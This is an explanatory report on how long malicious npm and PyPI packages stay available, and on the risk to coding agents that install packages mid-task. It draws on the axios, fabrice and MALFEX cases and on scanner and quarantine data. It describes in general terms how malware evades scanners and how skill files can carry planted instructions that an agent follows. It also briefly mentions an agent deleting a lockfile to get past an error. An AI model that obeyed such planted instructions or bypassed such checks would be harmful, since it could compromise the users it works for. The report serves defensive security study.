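# How long malicious packages stay available, and what that means for AI agents that install software mid-task

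## What dwell time measures and what happens during an install

Most programs contain a good deal of code that their developers downloaded from package registries, which are public services that store ready-made pieces of software called packages. The main registry is npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Nearly anyone can publish there. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 3.57 million packages on npm and notes that uploads become public without a mandatory scan. Some uploads are malware, and registries take them down once someone notices. The dwell time of a malicious package or version is the time from when it becomes available until the registry stops offering it. It can be a few hours or several years.

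Suppose that a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, needs a library for making web requests and runs a command to install it. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, picks the newest version, which an attacker published twenty minutes ago from the maintainer's stolen account. During the install, a script in the package runs automatically and installs a back door. The library works as usual, so the agent carries on. Twenty minutes later, outsiders spot the malware. The registry removes the version just under three hours after publication, long after the agent has finished its task. The agent is invented, but the publication and removal times come from a real attack on the JavaScript library axios in March 2026, as recorded in a maintainer's timeline that Solar Designer (2026) reposted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

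### From a name to running code

The agent in this example did not choose a version. When a command gives only a package's name, npm normally installs the version labeled "latest" in the registry. Projects that list their dependencies in a file usually give version ranges rather than exact versions, and npm writes these ranges by default. For example, ^1.2.0 accepts 1.2.0 and any later version below 2.0.0. As npm's *package-locks* explains, the same file can therefore produce different code on different days, because someone may have published a newer version in between.

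Much of the software that an install brings in is software nobody requested by name, because the package manager also fetches the package's dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. According to Guo and colleagues, an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages. Attackers exploit this. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker added a second package, which contained the malicious script, to axios's dependencies.

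An install script is code that runs automatically during installation, before anyone uses the package. It has legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine, but only 2.2% of npm packages declare one. The scripts run with all the privileges of the user who started the install. GitHub, which owns npm, explains in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* that attackers use them to steal credentials at once instead of waiting for a program to call the package. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that 56% acted on installation and 43% when a program used them. The share looks higher on PyPI. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which describes a detector that found 219 new malicious packages there, puts install-time attacks at 94.4%.

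npm has since closed part of this route. From version 12, released in July 2026, it no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A project keeps its list of approved packages in its own configuration file, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that the block extends to the automatic compiling of native components. Older installations behave as before: ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts* points out that the npm 11 releases shipped with Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, print a warning and run the scripts anyway. The change also leaves alone any malicious code that waits for a program to load the package. For an agent this may not buy much time, since it usually installs a library in order to run it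 a moment later.

Whether an install picks up a new malicious version depends largely on the lockfile, a file that records the exact versions a project uses. If those versions still fit the ranges set in the project's package.json, npm installs them again, even when newer ones exist. A stricter command, npm ci, stops with an error if the lockfile and package.json don't match, and never rewrites either file. A project with a month-old lockfile would not have picked up the malicious version during the three-hour axios attack. The risk comes from fresh installs, where npm looks up the current version in the registry. Adding a new library to a project is a fresh install, and npm's manual states that npm ci cannot add individual dependencies. An agent also makes a fresh install when it starts in an empty sandbox or deletes a lockfile to get past an error.

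If the package manager wrote the lockfile during those three hours, the lockfile names the malicious version, and later installs will request it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents a related effect in pnpm, another package manager for the npm registry. Version 10 of pnpm applies its optional check on how a release was published only when it first selects a version, so a later install keeps a recorded version that the check would have refused. Once the registry removes a malicious version, an install from a lockfile that names it should fail unless a copy survives in a local or company cache. Larsen and colleagues advised clearing those caches for this reason.

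### Six events and the intervals between them

A malicious package is published and usually first downloaded soon after. At some point a person or a scanner detects it. The finder then reports it, either privately to the registry or publicly, and the registry removes it. The last download may come after the removal.

Public reports can come before or after the registry removes the malicious code. In the axios case, users filed public reports about two hours before npm acted. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* disclosed its 219 packages publicly only after PyPI had removed them. The reporting lag, the time from when malicious code is published until someone publicly identifies it, can therefore be shorter or longer than the dwell time, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

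Users can still download some malicious packages after a takedown because other servers keep copies. Mirrors, which companies and universities run to speed up downloads, copy a registry on their own schedules. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that mirrors get no formal notice when PyPI removes a package, and that more than 1,000 malicious packages were still on PyPI mirrors around the start of May 2024. Similarly, packages for the programming language Go are mostly hosted on GitHub, but users fetch them through a proxy that keeps its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) presents 390 cases in which the researchers confirmed that the GitHub repository was gone and then obtained the malicious code from the proxy.

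Researchers have measured different parts of this timeline. Ohm and colleagues measure from upload to public advisory. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) splits the time at discovery, with an "incubated period" before it and a "residual period" from discovery to the last download. Santos-Grueiro reconstructs removal times for 41 malicious releases, which gives dwell time itself.

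| Interval | Starts at | Ends at | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lag | Publication | Public advisory | Ohm and colleagues |
| Incubated period | Publication | Discovery, as dated in a malware database | *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* |
| Residual period | Discovery | Last download | *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* |
| Dwell time | Publication | Removal by the registry | Santos-Grueiro |

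The first malicious axios version had a reporting lag of about 40 minutes and a dwell time of 2 hours and 54 minutes, so one study could correctly report a figure four times as large as another's, depending on which they measured. Differences between the sources for dates add smaller discrepancies. Larsen and colleagues end the axios window at 03:20 UTC, five minutes later than the maintainer's timeline does. Registries no longer serve the releases, so Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct removal times from advisories and postmortems, and marks the values that are inferred. Ohm and colleagues took upload dates from Libraries.io, a service that monitors registries. Their shortest interval is minus one day, which would be impossible for a dwell time but is correct here because a package had bundled malicious code from another package whose infection was already public.

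Average dwell time also depends on whether a study counts releases, packages or attacks. Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases belong to 15 packages and 12 attacks. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a single flood of 5,943 malicious uploads to PyPI. If a registry clears such a flood within a day, the average per package drops sharply, while the average per attack barely changes.

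### Averages, unfinished cases and malware nobody found

These durations are very uneven, so their mean and median can be far apart. If a registry removes nine malicious packages after one day and a tenth after 1,000 days, the median is one day and the mean is about 101 days. In Ohm and colleagues' data, the mean reporting lag is 209 days and the median is 67, which suggests a similar skew.

The median is the better guide to what usually happens to a malicious upload. The mean is the better guide to what is sitting in the registry on a given day, because long-lived packages pile up. If attackers published the ten imaginary packages afresh every day for years, the registry would come to hold about 1,009 of them at any moment, and 1,000 of those would be of the long-lived sort. Someone who picked a malicious package at random from the registry would almost never meet a typical one. (Downloads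 change the picture again, since a version of a popular library can reach more machines in an hour than an obscure package does in a year.)

Some packages are still online when a study ends, so the study can give only a minimum for how long they stay available. Statisticians call such durations censored. *MalGuard* (2025) reports 113 confirmed malicious packages on PyPI, of which the registry had removed 109 by the cut-off date. The four still online have little effect on the average dwell time. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) reports 339 new malicious packages and lists 61 that the researchers had reported but the registries had not yet removed. Dropping those 61 makes the average too short, because slow removals are the most likely to be missing. Treating the last day of the study as the removal date also makes it too short,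 but by less.

Survival curves handle this better. They show what share of packages is still online at each age, and a package that is still up counts for as long as researchers watched it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) uses such curves for accidental security flaws in legitimate packages and finds a median of about 71 months between the release of the first flawed version and the publication of the flaw. The median for deliberate malware may be very different.

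No statistical method can recover malware that nobody has found. Zhou and colleagues assembled 23,425 malicious packages from many catalogues and, to weed out false alarms, treated any package that the registry had not removed as not malicious. This rule is practical, but it excludes every malicious package that was still online. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. A study that used the same rule and ended in 2023 would have counted it as harmless. Zhou and colleagues also found that 80% of the packages in their collection appeared in only one source. This may be partly because security companies have little reason to repeat one another's finds, but so small an overlap is not good evidence that the catalogues together are complete.

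Undiscovered malware makes published durations too short, but the way researchers obtain samples can make them too long. Registries delete the code they take down, so researchers have to look for copies on mirrors, and Zhou and colleagues note that a package removed quickly may never reach one. Collections built from these copies therefore over-represent packages that stayed up longer. The observation period also affects the durations a study can find. The *MalGuard* team examined 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks, so its sample could not include a package that had already been online for a year. The team then reported the malicious packages it found, which influenced when they were removed.

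### Packages, skills and tool servers

For an agent, the relevant moment is the runtime install, when it fetches and runs software during a task without human review. The software can be an ordinary package, as in the axios example. A developer would have typed the name, perhaps checked the package's page to see how many others used it, and might have noticed odd output from a script. A colleague might later have reviewed the lockfile change. These checks were never strong, since few people read a library's source code, let alone that of its 79 dependencies, but they did slow the process down. A developer who waits a day to look at a new version lets other people run it first, and formal waiting periods rely on the same idea.

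Agents can also download skills, which are bundles of instructions, often with code, that teach an agent to do something new, such as filling in a certain kind of form. The harmful part of a skill can be plain English rather than code, such as an instruction to run a command or send a file somewhere. The agent may follow it because agents are meant to follow a skill's instructions. Before agents could fetch skills themselves, a person selected one, could read its text, and copied it into place.

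A tool server is a program that runs alongside the agent and offers it tools, such as mailbox search, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To set one up, a person used to edit a configuration file, enter a password or access key, and decide what the server could access. Many tool servers are npm packages, and the configuration often starts them with npx, a command that can download and run a package in one step. npm's new block on install scripts offers little protection here, because the user or agent has asked to run the program itself. The server may then stay active for the whole session with access to the key. If npm removes the package during that time, new downloads stop, but the copy already running continues.

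## The 209-day average and packages that stayed up for years

The mean reporting lag of 209 days covers 174 packages, although Ohm and colleagues knew the names of 469. They began collecting in July 2019 from the vulnerability database Snyk, security advisories for each programming language and researchers' blogs, and updated the collection in January 2020. They left out another 59 packages that researchers had published as demonstrations. The names were easy to find, but the team had to search old mirrors, internet archives and research collections for the code. They recovered the code for 37 of the 41 packages from the RubyGems (Ruby) registry, 28 of the 44 from PyPI, 109 of the 374 from npm, and none of the ten from Maven Central (Java).

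All the study's statistics cover only the recovered packages, although dating a package requires just an upload record and an advisory, not the code. The other 295 may have had quite different lags. Copies were more likely to survive for packages that stayed up longer, so the 209-day average may well be too high even for the malware known at the time.

The 209-day average measures the time until a malicious package is publicly reported, not until it is removed. The paper says such a package "is available for 209 days" on average before a public report, which is easy to shorten into a claim about removal.

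The lags range from minus one day to 1,216. The negative lag is for version 2.1.1 of eslint-config-airbnb-standard, an npm package of settings for a code checker. It bundled code from eslint-scope 3.7.2, a hijacked release that stole developers' credentials and was already publicly known. Removing eslint-scope 3.7.2 from the registry could not have removed this copy. The longest lag is for rpc-websocket 0.7.7, also on npm. An attacker published that version after taking over the abandoned package, and it went unreported for more than three years.

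### Why the mean is three times the median

Half of the 174 packages had a lag of 67 days or less, so the slower half must have averaged at least 351 days for the overall mean to reach 209. rpc-websocket alone adds seven days to the mean. The lags also have a standard deviation of 258 days, which is larger than the mean and another sign of how uneven they are.

One attack on PyPI included both a long-lived package and a short-lived one. On December 11, 2018, someone uploaded jeilyfish, which downloaded a script to steal login and signing keys from Windows machines. On November 29, 2019, the same attacker uploaded python3-dateutil, which contained no malicious code itself but listed jeilyfish as a dependency. PyPI deleted both on December 12, 2019, the day someone reported them, so jeilyfish had stayed up for 366 days and python3-dateutil for 13. Perhaps jeilyfish would have lasted much longer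 if the attacker had not uploaded the second package.

Ohm and colleagues sorted 157 of the 174 packages into 21 groups that share code or depend on one another. The other 17 stand alone, so the average is based on about 38 separate attacks. The largest group, around a look-alike package called crossenv, has 36 members, a fifth of the sample. The attacker uploaded 11 of them within 15 minutes in July 2017 and the other 25 within half an hour that August. A single lucky discovery could have determined the lag for all 36.

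The study compares the registries without giving figures. PyPI had the highest average, npm had the widest variation, and RubyGems tended to find malware sooner. Some of the RubyGems result may be due to when the data was collected. Malicious uploads there surged in 2019, and collection ended in January 2020, too soon for any of them to show a lag of much more than a year. The cutoff also shortens the measured lags of later packages on all the registries, so it works against the bias from surviving copies. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

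The 209-day average comes from reports about malware from 2015 to 2019, and it is a poor guide to how fast a registry will remove a malicious upload today. The malicious axios releases of 2026, for example, were removed in under three hours.

### Malware that nobody had reported

Ohm and colleagues could only time malware that someone had already found. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology looked for malware that no one had found yet. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021, describes their scan of more than a million packages on PyPI, npm and RubyGems. The researchers used samples from 312 known attacks to decide what to look for. Their software examined each package's metadata, analyzed its code without running it, and ran packages to watch for suspicious behavior. The team then checked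 the flagged packages and refined its rules. None of the three registries reviewed uploads this way at the time.

The scan found 339 new malicious packages: 7 on PyPI, 41 on npm and 291 on RubyGems. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. The RubyGems count seems at odds with the earlier finding that this registry detected malware sooner. Ohm and colleagues had found only 41 known malicious packages there. RubyGems may have acted quickly on the malware that people noticed and missed the rest, or the scan may have caught a large batch soon after its upload. Either way, a registry can have a short average lag for known malicious packages and still contain many unknown ones.

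The registries confirmed and removed 278 (82%) of the reported packages and left the other 61 online. They may have doubted that some of these were malicious. *Contagious Interview Campaign Escalates With 67 Malicious npm Packages* (Boychenko, 2025), written for the security company Socket, describes a more recent North Korean operation on npm. Of the 67 packages, 27 were still live when the article came out, though npm may have removed them soon afterwards.

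### Three years and eight months on PyPI

The package fabrice, which stole Amazon cloud credentials, had a dwell time of more than 1,300 days on PyPI, and all but about two of those days came before the public report. That dwell time is longer than the maximum reporting lag in Ohm and colleagues' data. Someone uploaded fabrice in March 2021 as a look-alike of fabric, a popular library for running commands on remote servers. Socket's *Malicious Python Package Typosquats Popular 'fabric' SSH Library, Exfiltrates AWS Credentials* (2024) made it public on November 6, 2024. PyPI deleted it around November 8, according to StableBuild, a service that keeps copies of deleted packages.

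The attacker published 14 versions of fabrice between March and September 2021, and secure.software, ReversingLabs's package-checking site, classifies all of them as malicious. The last, from September 8, 2021, stayed up for three years and two months. A study that counts each release separately would record fabrice as 14 cases of more than three years each.

People who installed it by mistake got a nearly complete copy of fabric, with documentation and a working command. The attacker had added malicious code to one file, and it ran as soon as a program loaded the library. On Windows and Linux, it installed further programs. On other systems, in practice Macs, it read the user's access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and sent them to the attacker's server. The code suppressed its own error messages and assembled the server's address from short fragments, so a search of the source for web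 addresses would have found nothing.

TechRadar's *AWS keys stolen by malicious PyPI package with thousands of downloads* gives another reason for the delay. The attacker uploaded fabrice before PyPI introduced its newer scanning tool, and the tool did not scan older packages. A cautious user might have taken the package's age as a good sign, even though its age was the reason the tool had not scanned it.

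By secure.software's count, fabrice had 37,804 downloads, or about 28 a day. The number of victims was probably much lower, because mirrors and security scanners also download packages. Datadog Security Labs makes this point about a group of npm packages that stayed up for about two weeks and had at least 2,240 downloads. Many of those downloads probably came from automated scrapers, and some came after npm had replaced the packages with empty ones. If only a few people a day used fabrice, few people could have noticed something wrong.

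### MALFEX: one operator, many packages

An npm campaign called MALFEX started in August 2023 and drew wide attention in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) reports that the security companies Checkmarx and CloudSEK attribute it to a single person, who published twelve packages. The companies flagged eight of them as malicious. The packages infected Windows machines with programs for stealing data or controlling the computer remotely. Although the campaign was three years old, three of the eight packages were only eleven days old when the article appeared.

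The long-lived package is function-flag, which dates from July 2024 and accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It was still available on October 7, 2026, after roughly 800 days. *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026) had covered CloudSEK's findings on the campaign a week earlier, on September 30. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) notes that security advisories did not cover all the threats. Tools that compare a project's dependencies with lists of known malware can't warn about a package missing from those lists.

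function-flag produces ASCII art, pictures made of text characters. In its latest version, an install script runs what looks like a harmless example, which draws some text in a font named Bloody. The choice of that font triggers a hidden routine that downloads a program and runs it in an invisible window. A companion package, function-color, has no payload of its own and lists function-flag as a dependency, much as python3-dateutil did with jeilyfish.

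Three of the newer packages, native-runner, img-to-native and cdn-img-fetch, worked together to install a program that stole data from browsers, chat accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. npm removed the first two after about two days. The operator began uploading replacements 35 hours later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026). cdn-img-fetch stayed up for another ten days, and one of the replacements, runhelper, looked for its hidden code in a folder named cdn-img-fetch. runhelper was available for less than 13 hours before its publisher apparently withdrew it. The same evening, the operator uploaded imgdecode, which was still available on October 17.

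The table gives the dates for fabrice and the MALFEX packages, including the three replacements.

| Package | First published | Public report | Removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fabrice (PyPI) | March 2021 | November 6, 2024 | About November 8, 2024 | 37,804 |
| function-flag | July 2024 | By October 6, 2026 | Still up on October 7, 2026 | 37,419 |
| function-color | August 2023 or later | By October 6, 2026 | Still up on October 7, 2026 | Among the other 3,348 |
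| tlxbnhd, tldriver, mxdriver | August 2023 or later | By October 6, 2026 | Gone by October 7, 2026 | Among the other 3,348 |
| native-runner, img-to-native | September 26, 2026 | By October 6, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | Among the other 3,348 |
| cdn-img-fetch | September 26, 2026 | By October 6, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Among the other 3,348 |
| imgbundle | September 30, 2026 | By October 17, 2026 | October 7, 2026 | – |
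| runhelper | September 30, 2026 | By October 17, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | – |
| imgdecode | September 30, 2026 | By October 17, 2026 | Still up on October 17, 2026 | 979 |

Most of the dwell times that can be calculated here are short, and the median of the five completed MALFEX cases is about two days. Yet from July 2024 until at least October 17, 2026, npm always offered at least one of this operator's malicious packages. Dwell times measure how quickly npm removes a given upload. They are much less informative about how long an attacker can keep reaching people, because uploading a replacement takes the attacker so little effort.

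The operator did little to hide who made the packages. The account names included malfexkkj, malfex_user and malfexteste2, and after the first removals, an account called malfexteste8 published imgdecode. function-flag stayed online for over two years even though its description credited the "Malfex team".

### What keeps malware from being noticed

fabrice and function-flag both did the job they advertised, so their users had no failed program to investigate. A coding agent that carries on once the library works, as in the axios example, would have accepted fabrice too.

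Having many users does little to expose malicious code that stays inactive for nearly all of them. The npm package event-stream had about 1.5 million downloads a week in 2018, and some 1,600 other packages used it. The alleged attacker gained control by asking the original developer to hand over its maintenance. The harmful code was encrypted in a dependency called flatmap-stream, and the decryption key was the short description of one particular package, so the code could not decrypt itself inside any other program. Where it did run, it also checked how much money a cryptocurrency wallet held. A developer working on any other program could install event-stream, test it thoroughly and see nothing wrong, because the harmful code stayed encrypted.

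Ohm and colleagues found such a condition in 41% of the packages they studied. Two of them, jqeury on npm and active-support on RubyGems, first looked up an internet address and stopped if they got no usable answer, which tends to happen in a sealed test environment. Safety's *What 36 Malicious npm Packages Can Do to Your Infrastructure* describes code that ran only if the computer's name matched the intended target, for example by containing "prod", a common label for machines that serve real customers. To trigger the malicious code in a sandbox, researchers have to guess which condition it checks for.

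Other packages contain little that a scanner could recognize. About a third of those in the 2020 study existed mainly to download a second program. The MALFEX chain split the work among three packages. One fetched an image with encrypted data inside it, a second decrypted the data and a third ran the result. The later imgdecode package has nine lines of JavaScript, which load a compiled Windows file that is much harder to read.

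Neither the chain nor imgdecode needs an install script, and neither does indexed-btree, an npm package with millions of downloads. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that the loader was in the code that runs when a program uses the package. A scanner that concentrates on install scripts would miss all of them, and npm 12's default block on such scripts would not stop them.

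Finally, a check at upload happens only once, with the rules in place that day. An attacker can publish something useful and harmless, wait until the intended target depends on it, and add the malicious part in an update. A package that gets past the scanner may not face another check until a researcher happens to look at it. The Georgia Institute of Technology team found its 339 packages by searching those already in the registries, and a similar search of PyPI with the newer scanner might have caught fabrice years earlier.

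## Malicious packages on PyPI, from upload to last download

PyPI makes uploads available immediately, and scanning happens afterwards. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind PyPI, said in mid-2026 on the Talk Python podcast episode *Security of everything at PyCon 2026* that there is too much to review first. In 2025, developers published 3.9 million files on PyPI and created more than 130,000 projects (a project is a package with all its versions), according to PyPI (2025). Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, gives a more recent rate of over 900 new projects a day, more than double the 2025 average.

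PyPI itself flags new names that resemble existing ones, and since July 2026 it has refused new files for releases older than 14 days. Before that, someone with a stolen publishing key could have added a malicious file to a release that had been stable for years, though PyPI's maintainers know of no such case.

Outside companies and volunteers do most of the searching for malicious code, and PyPI has no commercial contract with them. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, singled out one of them on the Talk Python podcast: Kamil Mankowski, whose tools often report a malicious upload within about 30 minutes of publication.

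### What scanners catch, and at what cost

PyPI began piloting its own malware scanner in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025, *One Detector Fits All*). The pilot was apparently running in March 2021, when fabrice, the look-alike that stayed up for more than three years, was uploaded.

The same paper describes a newer detector, built mainly at the software company SAP and the French research institute EURECOM. It reads a package's source code without running it, counts features such as sensitive function calls and encoded text, and turns the counts into a score. The user chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The researchers collected 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, and set the detector to flag about 0.1% of harmless releases. It found 92 malicious releases (about 2.5 a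 day), missed another 124, and raised 81 false alarms (about 2.2 a day).

The table shows the results other settings would have produced on the same releases. The review times are based on the researchers' assumption of one minute per alert and include correct alerts as well as false alarms.

| Harmless releases flagged, at most | Malicious releases found, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Review time per week |
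|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 21 minutes |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 33 minutes |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 29 hours |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 87 hours |

Only about one release in 426 was malicious, so even a low error rate on harmless releases creates a lot of work. At the 1% setting, there are more than four false alarms for every malicious release caught. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the 0.1% setting suits PyPI because checking its false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, and the maintainers had said they could spare 20. But the maintainers have to check every alert to learn which are false, so the full 33 minutes is the fairer figure. That is still not much time, but the 0.1% setting catches fewer than half of the malicious releases.

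The true share may be lower still. The total of 216 comes from two databases of known malware and the detectors' own confirmed finds, so malware that nobody noticed counts as harmless. Results on test collections are also a poor guide to live performance. At the 1% setting, an earlier version of the detector found 95% of the malicious packages in a standard collection but only 69% of those in a live feed from late 2024. Rewriting the malicious code in the standard collection without changing what it did reduced the detection rate from 95% to 24%. Training on such rewritten code raised it to 87%.

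Malicious code may also be moving out of the installation step. Of the 92 releases, 35 (38%) had it in setup.py, which runs when pip, Python's usual package manager, installs a package from source. The other 57 had it in files that run later. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reported an install-time share of 94.4%, although the two samples came from different detectors.

A company that monitors only the packages it uses can use a far more sensitive setting than PyPI can. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms in 37 days across 1,596 releases of 584 packages that a large software company depends on. No attack hit any of those packages during that time, so the trial could not measure how many attacks the detector would have caught.

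### Quarantine and who can trigger it

A scanner's finding has no effect on PyPI until someone reports it. People used to report malware by email. In March 2024, PyPI added a button that lets any logged-in user report a package, with a field for a link to the suspicious lines of code (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). It also began testing an interface that lets selected researchers' tools file reports directly.

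Until August 2024, the main response available to PyPI administrators was to delete the whole project. Deletion is very hard to undo, so doubtful cases had to wait until an administrator had time to study them. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the alternative administrators have used since. A quarantined project disappears from the index that package managers use, so pip can't find it. The owner can't change the project, and an administrator later restores or deletes it. Administrators often handle reports from a phone at night or on weekends, and quarantine lets them act before they are certain.

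PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one. Its code was deliberately hard to read, which breaks PyPI's rules, and the owner fixed it. A single reversal suggests either that reports were very accurate or that administrators were still using quarantine mainly for clear cases.

As designed in 2024, quarantine covers an entire project. That suits a look-alike package, which usually has a single release. But if an attacker hijacks an established library, quarantine also blocks new installs of its older, harmless versions. PyPI considered quarantining single releases but put it off because it expected such cases to be rare.

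Since August 2025, package managers and mirrors have been able to read a project's status from the index (PyPI, 2025). A package manager can use this to report why an install of a quarantined project failed. Without that information, a coding agent might reasonably conclude that it had the name wrong and try another. The change doesn't make quarantine any stricter, since PyPI already offers no files for quarantined projects.

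In 2024 only administrators could quarantine a project, but PyPI was considering automatic quarantine after reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. An automatic system was working by spring 2026. It gives extra weight to reports from people who have raised almost no false alarms. When the reports about a project carry enough weight, the system quarantines it without an administrator, though a person still makes the final decision.

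The automated system quarantined telnyx, a library for a telecommunications service, after an attacker published malicious versions of it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from first report to quarantine as 1 hour and 57 minutes. The same campaign hit LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models, which was quarantined 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report, apparently by an administrator. Automatic quarantine removes the wait for an administrator, but it can't happen until the right people have reported the package.

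### How fast PyPI responds to a report

PyPI's oldest detailed figures are in its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* from September 2023, which used 1,303 email threads from the previous five months or so. The report measured response time as the gap between the first and last message in a thread, and most response times were under about eight hours. The slowest cases are missing because the analysis left out threads with more than four messages, as well as seven responses that took over 14 days. PyPI then moved its malware reports to a shared inbox and published early results from that system.

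| Period | What PyPI timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2023 | First to last email in a thread | Most under about 8 hours |
| September 2023, new inbox | Report to response, 31 conversations | 80% within 1 hour, all within 12 hours |
| 2025 | Report to handling, over 2,000 reports | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, longest 4 days |
| 2026, LiteLLM | First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes |
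| 2026, telnyx | First report to quarantine | 1 hour 57 minutes |

PyPI describes the 2025 figures as significant progress, but that is hard to confirm from what it has published. In the last two weeks before the new inbox, 68% of 59 conversations had a response within one hour. That looks better than 66% within four hours, but the sample is small and an emailed response isn't quite the same as a handled report. The workload has also grown. Larson counts more than 2,800 malware reports in the year or so up to PyCon US in May 2026.

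Every row in the table counts time from the report, so PyPI's figures leave out the period between upload and report, which the 209-day average covers. The package fabrice would count as about two days if timed from its public report.

For LiteLLM and telnyx, PyPI also published the time from upload to first report. The first report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes for LiteLLM, out of a total exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, and after 1 hour and 45 minutes for telnyx, out of 3 hours and 42 minutes. Even in these fast cases, about half the exposure passed before anyone told PyPI. Both were well-known libraries, and LiteLLM's users alone sent 13 reports.

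### Downloads after discovery

Quarantine and deletion stop ordinary installs, but some downloads continue. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* used PyPI's public download records for 861 malicious packages to compare the incubated period, before discovery, with the residual period, from discovery to the last download. The residual period was longer for 622 packages, which the paper gives as 72.34%.

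This figure is easy to misread. A package discovered after one day and last downloaded after three counts toward the 72.34%. A single late download, perhaps by a researcher, can also make a residual period very long. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites the figure as the share of malicious packages that remain on mirrors after a public report, although it shares some authors with the original paper. The original calculation compared two periods and did not involve a search of mirrors.

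In the study, the residual period lasted over two months for 40% of the packages, and the incubated period lasted that long for 28%. About 31% had more than 100 downloads after discovery. Downloads of two look-alikes, libpeshka and djanga, continued for 1,500 days.

In a separate check of mirrors, the team found that of 2,035 malicious packages, Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661, Tencent's had 1,362 and Alibaba's had only five. One cause is that Bandersnatch, a common program for running a mirror, may copy new packages without carrying over later deletions. The highest shares are probably inflated because the team had collected deleted packages from some of these mirrors, including Tsinghua's and Tencent's.

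A later search suggests that some mirrors had removed many of their malicious packages. At the start of May 2024, PackageIntel found 781 malicious packages on Tsinghua's mirror and 168 on Tencent's. Beijing Foreign Studies University's mirror had nine, compared with 1,638 in the earlier study. The two searches used different lists of packages, so the drop is only a rough indication of how many were removed.

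### Old lockfiles that still work

Mirrors may not explain all the late downloads, because PyPI itself keeps the files of deleted packages. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), published by Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, shows how an install can still reach them. Kamil Mankowski, the volunteer whose fast reports Fiedler praised, wrote it.

Mankowski uploaded a harmless package to PyPI's test site and added it to a project managed with uv, a popular package manager, which recorded it in a lockfile. Mankowski then deleted the package from the index and tried to install the project in a fresh environment with uv's local cache turned off. The ordinary install command failed because the package no longer existed, but uv sync, which follows the lockfile, installed it without a warning.

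Deleting a package removes its entry from the index but leaves the files on PyPI's file server, where anyone with the exact address can still download them. uv records these addresses in its lockfile and, to save time, later downloads from them directly, without consulting the index. Of the four package managers Mankowski tested, only uv did this. Quarantine also hides a project from the index, so its files may still be downloadable this way, although the experiment didn't test that.

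An attacker could exploit this. North Korean groups, for example, have posed as recruiters and sent programmers test assignments whose code depends on malicious packages. If such an assignment stays online and includes a uv lockfile, the attack keeps working even if PyPI deletes the package quickly. The attacker could even upload a package, delete it before most scanners have checked it, and rely on the lockfile to install it. A coding agent asked to get an unfamiliar repository running may well use uv sync, the normal command for a project with a uv lockfile.

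There is little evidence that this happens often. Mankowski's best example is umap, a legitimate package that its owner had deleted. In early 2026, about two months after the deletion, its last legitimate version still had more than 1,000 downloads, mostly through uv sync. A few other deleted packages mostly had a handful of downloads by browsers and mirroring programs. Mankowski suspects the overall scale is small.

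Still, these files could explain downloads that puzzled the 2023 team. The team found 37 packages that had recent downloads, although some of their versions were on none of the 14 mirrors it searched. It concluded that other mirrors must have those versions, but the downloads could also have come from PyPI's own file server.

### How far malware databases lag behind

An agent, or a program acting for it, can look up a package in a public malware database before installing it. The Open Source Security Foundation runs a free collection of malicious-package reports covering several registries. An article on its site explains how to query such records through OSV, a public vulnerability database.

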